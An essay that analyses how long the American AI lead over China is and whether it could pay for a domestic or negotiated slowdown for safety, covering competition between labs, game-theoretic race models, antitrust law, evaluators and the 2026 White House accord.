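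### Why the published verdicts differ

Published assessments of the cost of oversight range from negligible to many times larger than the lead, but they are based on very different amounts of oversight.

| Source | Verdict | Lead | Amount of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | Negligible cost | Tenfold in compute, or one to two years | 1 to 2% of training costs |
| Parrack | Affordable | Nine to one in compute, a few months in research | A slower pace of R&D |
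| Amodei | Possible without losing the lead | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | An extra year or two |
| Anthropic | A much longer lead is possible | At least several months, rising to 12 to 24 | No amount given |
| AI Futures Project | Lead far too short | 4 to 8 months, with about a year to catch up | Many years |

Alexander and the AI Futures Project disagree about the length of the lead, but their conclusions differ only because they consider delays of different lengths. Alexander asked whether modest laws would lose the race, and the few days of delay he expected would fit within a lead of only four months. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project asked whether the lead would last until researchers could align superintelligence with high confidence. They expected that to take many years, so even a two-year lead would be too short.

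The AI Futures Project and Parrack agree that the United States has room for a limited slowdown, and the project recommends one. They disagree more about China's speed. The project treats the lead as about a year, which a halt would use up, while Parrack argues that the compute advantage could let American labs slow down and still draw ahead. If China's speed on its own is about half of America's and the copying stops, Parrack is right that a moderate cap need not use up the lead. If Chinese labs can keep up on their own, the lead runs out, though a large stock of chips would delay that.

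Parrack's argument also requires a smaller reserve. But someone who thinks having the best model matters far more than the number of copies could accept all of Parrack's compute figures and still reject the conclusion.

The extra year or two that Amodei wanted is harder to fit into the budget. If China did not slow down and three months were held in reserve, it would require a gap of 15 to 27 months, but he put the actual gap at six to 12 months. Even a 12-month gap would leave a budget of only nine months. With that gap, a one-year delay would fit only if a quarter of it passed on to China, and a two-year delay only if more than three fifths did.

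The waiting period Amodei proposed would use much less of the lead than that, but it would also achieve less. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had described. The lead may therefore be large enough for the measures in his second essay but not for the extra time described in his first.

An agreement with China could make up the difference. If both countries slowed down equally, k would be 1 and the lead would not limit the delay. The third step of Amodei's September plan was to seek such coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Lifland noticed that the November essay says little about it, and took Amodei to mean that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks very small. On the figures here, a domestic slowdown could do that only if alignment turns out to need just months of extra time, or if the American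 lead becomes much larger.

Anthropic's May paper, *2028*, describes how the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if chip controls tighten and illicit copying stops. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times the compute available to China's AI sector. At the growth rates used earlier, that advantage amounts to a lead of 11 to 16 months if ideas spread freely and about 31 months if Chinese labs have to discover everything themselves. A lead of 18 to 24 months would therefore require the United States to protect many of its ideas as well as its chips.

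The forecast also depends on governments acting. In the paper's other scenario, they fail to act and China remains only a few months behind. The United States has taken some of the recommended steps since May, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only six months behind when it came out in October. A government that committed to a year's delay based on the forecast would be relying on a lead it did not yet have.

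Anthropic wanted a long lead mainly so that democracies could set the rules for AI and negotiate with China from a strong position. Both purposes call for keeping much of the lead in reserve. A government that kept nine months of a 12-month lead for bargaining would have only three months for oversight, one month less than if it had a seven-month lead and kept three months in reserve.

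## Who can decide to use the lead

Several competing companies hold the American lead over China. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the United States had at least five frontier AI labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He said that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark, and he called this a blessing.

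The same competition makes the national lead hard to spend on oversight. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone will lose its place at home before the country loses its lead abroad. Let d be the leading company's lead over its nearest American rival and C the delay it accepts, both in months. If the rival carries on as before, then:

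delay to the American frontier = the smaller of C and d

Suppose the company is two months ahead of its American rival and seven months ahead of China. If it delays by four months, it falls two months behind the rival, and the American frontier moves back only two months. The United States still leads China by at least five months, but the best American model now comes from a company that may have taken no extra care.

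By the earlier estimate, a lab that halves its research compute keeps about 70 per cent of its speed. If only the leading company did this, it would lose its two-month lead in under seven months. If a rule made all the American labs do it, the rival would slow down too. It would need almost three months, instead of two, to reach the leader's current position, so the leader would be slightly safer in first place than before.

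Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. So David Sacks's advice that a worried company can slow down without permission is sound only for dangers from that company's own models.

### How competition affects safety

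*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

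If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3, so it does not try. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could expect 0.35 from losing but almost 0.4 from winning with a safety level just under 0.4, so it would cut its precautions and overtake the leader.

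The leader's safety level therefore depends on its nearest rival. The model does not measure leads in months, but suppose that ten months counted as one unit of capability and that enmity was 1 between all rivals. A two-month lead over the nearest American rival would allow a safety level of only 0.2. If a common rule removed the threat from other American companies, a seven-month lead over China would allow 0.7. Without that rule, domestic competition would limit the leader to 0.4 even if American companies felt only half as much enmity towards each other as towards China.

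The danger also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
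| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer behind. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. In this example, information about rivals adds to the danger because a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if every team knows every other team's strength than if each knows only its own.

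How information affects risk matters for any plan to publish how labs use their compute or to let outsiders watch them work. Later research is more favourable to openness. According to the literature review in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

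### Giving one developer more compute

Armstrong and colleagues treated capability as fixed. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are:

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where p = B × X_p^β

A developer spends X_s compute on safety and X_p on performance, p is its performance, and the other letters are constants. A powerful system is harder to make safe when θ is larger. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

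Extra compute does not always make a developer safer. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, doubling its compute lowers that chance to 74 per cent when θ is 2 and raises it to 83 per cent when θ is 0.5. Among identical competitors, cheaper compute for everyone reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. A country with a huge lead in chips could therefore see its companies use that lead to race each other.

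A large enough subsidy to one developer can leave the others with almost no chance of winning. The favoured developer can then use its cheap compute for safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger because it makes performance matter more without ending the race. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its competitors is not reliably a good idea either, since they may respond by taking less care over safety.

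This is an argument for concentrating compute much more than the United States does now, as the fictional government does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But the government would have to choose a winner, end the competition that Baasch praised, and trust one company with enormous power. The model also assumes that the winner cares only about winning. If the winner wants more powerful AI for its own sake, the result no longer strictly holds, because the winner may keep pushing performance after its rivals have dropped out.

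These results come from a computer search over a limited set of values, not a mathematical proof. Both models cover a single round, so a lead cannot shrink while its owner uses it. Neither includes distillation, theft or export controls. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team knows exactly how much safety its precautions provide, which no real lab does. Jensen and colleagues start from the same assumption, but also consider developers who are wrong about how hard safety is to achieve. The models show why competing labs may take too few precautions, but a government can't use them to work out how many months of delay to impose.

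### Agreements between companies

The companies could agree to slow down together. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 3 September 2026), five state legislators urged all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent checks on whether each lab complied. The legislators had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to move faster than governments could.

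Such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause could fall into this group. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

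A court might weigh the benefits, but safety would be an uncertain defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Felstead thinks a looser design would be easier to defend. Each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and order pauses. But one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work, which makes the legal risk hard to remove. A lab that slows down on its own under public pressure runs little legal risk but has no assurance that its competitors will slow down too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs for a six-month pause in 2023, and none paused.

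The law could change without a new statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect joint safety work. New guidance could make companies less nervous, but it would not bind the courts or force a reluctant company to take part.

### Laws, compute limits and evaluators

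A law requiring labs to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind companies that would not sign a voluntary agreement. In June, Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, then AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps did not have to happen strictly in order. He acknowledged that some forms of company coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

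In November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace frontier progress more generally. The speed limit and the pacing would use up some of the lead directly. The assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly show whether labs were following the rules and whether their models were safe. A law limited to such checks would use up much less of the lead, but companies would still be racing each other.

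Amodei also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and wanted companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points. But letting states go further makes a national lead harder to manage, because stricter state limits could remain in force even if China began to catch up and Congress relaxed the federal ones.

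A government-set compute cap, checked by outside auditors, would slow the domestic race most directly. It would not make the competitors equal, because a lab with twice as many chips could still do twice as much research. Such caps were still proposals in late 2026.

The government did slow some companies that year, by other means. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This shows that an American administration can hold back a product quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the administration could limit research inside a lab, because a company can keep using a model internally when customers cannot buy it.

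Embedded evaluators could help with that problem. Under Amodei's plan, an outside organisation such as METR would have the same kind of access as employees. Its staff would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September and had begun working with evaluators by the time of his November essay.

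Evaluators cannot slow anyone down by themselves, but a limit does little if a competitor can secretly ignore it. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that the companies must first agree whether to measure the models' capabilities, the use of compute, or the division of resources between products and research. Singer adds that verification is a young science and nobody yet knows exactly what is technically possible.

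### What the companies and the White House agreed to

Over the summer of 2026, American AI companies moved towards a common position on the pace of AI development, at least in public. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause it. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

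On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By mid-September the statement had nearly 1,400 signatures.

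The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The signatories agreed on building a way to slow down, but the statement did not settle when to use it, which is harder to agree on.

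The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

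The companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a ten-member board to police AI safety. The accord includes most of the companies that a joint slowdown would need, and its auditors could one day check whether companies comply with a limit. But it contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and Trump presented it as a way to keep moving fast.

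Voters were less enthusiastic about rapid AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent of respondents said slowing it would be good, and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That gives politicians some reason to act, though the poll does not show how many people would accept a smaller lead over China in return.

### Objections to a binding slowdown

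Many opponents argue that a slowdown would help China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says the AI race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on Chinese AI.

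According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking. His reply addresses the worry about superintelligence if the slowdown is no longer than the lead. It does not address the worry about open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to be able to recall their models would prevent American companies from releasing open-weight ones. A cap on research compute would not have this effect. Lawmakers could also exempt models well behind the frontier.

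A rule might also outlast the lead that justified it. Suppose Congress took six months to repeal a limit after China began to catch up. If the limit had halved American research compute and China kept up its speed, the United States would lose another 1.8 months of its lead during the delay. Under a 15 per cent cap, which roughly halves research speed, it would lose about three months, as much as the whole reserve in the earlier examples.

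Lawmakers could make the limit expire unless they renewed it, or let an agency relax it when the gap fell below a certain level. An automatic trigger would be risky, since one strong Chinese model can cut the measured gap by almost three months in a day. Events in 2026 suggest that leaving the decision to a president is at least as risky. In May, Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The version he later signed relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation. A president who treats any loss of speed as a threat to the lead seems more likely to lift a limit too soon than too late.

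Others distrust the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, warns that Amodei's rules could entrench Anthropic and amount to regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself. There are good reasons to take this seriously, since the leader stays in front for longer if all labs slow down equally. Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. For example, $25 million of testing is 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion research budget but 5 per cent of a $500 million one. Amodei himself said one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

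Some of his proposals, such as keeping full liability and letting states pass stricter laws, would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. The sensible response to the conflict of interest is to have people outside the companies write and check the limits, and to exempt developers too small to affect the frontier. Felstead would similarly keep any antitrust exemption narrow so that companies could not use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

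### Time for safety, or time to negotiate

Even if the United States could bind all its companies, it would still have to decide what the lead is for. It could use the lead to give itself a safety margin, as Amodei's domestic proposals would, or to bring China into an agreement.

Supporters of an international agreement want far more time than the lead can provide. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to carry out a "verified slowdown", spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a coalition led by the two countries. It would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available. Much of the proposal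 concerns verification because the two governments do not trust each other.

The race models give some support for negotiating. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two teams allows the leader as much extra safety as doubling its lead. The paper suggests building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Jensen and colleagues cite a related result by Stafford and Trager that if two competitors are not too close in capability, the leader has a reason to share some technology with the other if the other agrees to leave the race. A long lead could therefore make a deal easier to reach, because the United States would have more to offer and would risk less by sharing it.

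Under the same formula, an effort to lengthen the lead can backfire. If new export controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much chip controls add to Chinese hostility. But the risk is real for a plan like Amodei's, which seeks safety cooperation with China while maintaining export controls.

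In China's first public response to the September appeals for pacing, its Foreign Ministry called them "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. The suspicion is understandable, since the American who made the best-known appeal also campaigns to keep advanced chips out of China. If both countries slowed down equally and the chip controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments have taken at least one small step. In September, the White House announced work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

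Some critics doubt that the United States and China are in the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The article cites evidence that the idea of a race misrepresents China's priorities and has made international cooperation harder. If China mainly wants useful AI in its factories, the United States could keep a smaller reserve, because China would be less likely to exploit a pause by rushing towards superintelligence. But the US government cannot be sure that China's priorities would stay the same once China neared the frontier.

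The commentator Stefan Bauschard has asked what it means to lead in AI. The United States leads in chips and in the best models, while China leads in downloads of open-weight models and perhaps in using AI in manufacturing. Slowing frontier research would reduce only the US lead in models. A government that cares most about military strength at the frontier may want to keep all of that lead, while one that cares more about economic use could give up much of it.

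A country that uses up its whole lead on safety has little left to bargain with, but a moderate slowdown could serve both purposes for a while. If American labs halved their research compute during a year of talks and China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by 3.6 months. That would leave about three months of a seven-month lead, but if the talks failed, the United States would have to speed up again soon afterwards.
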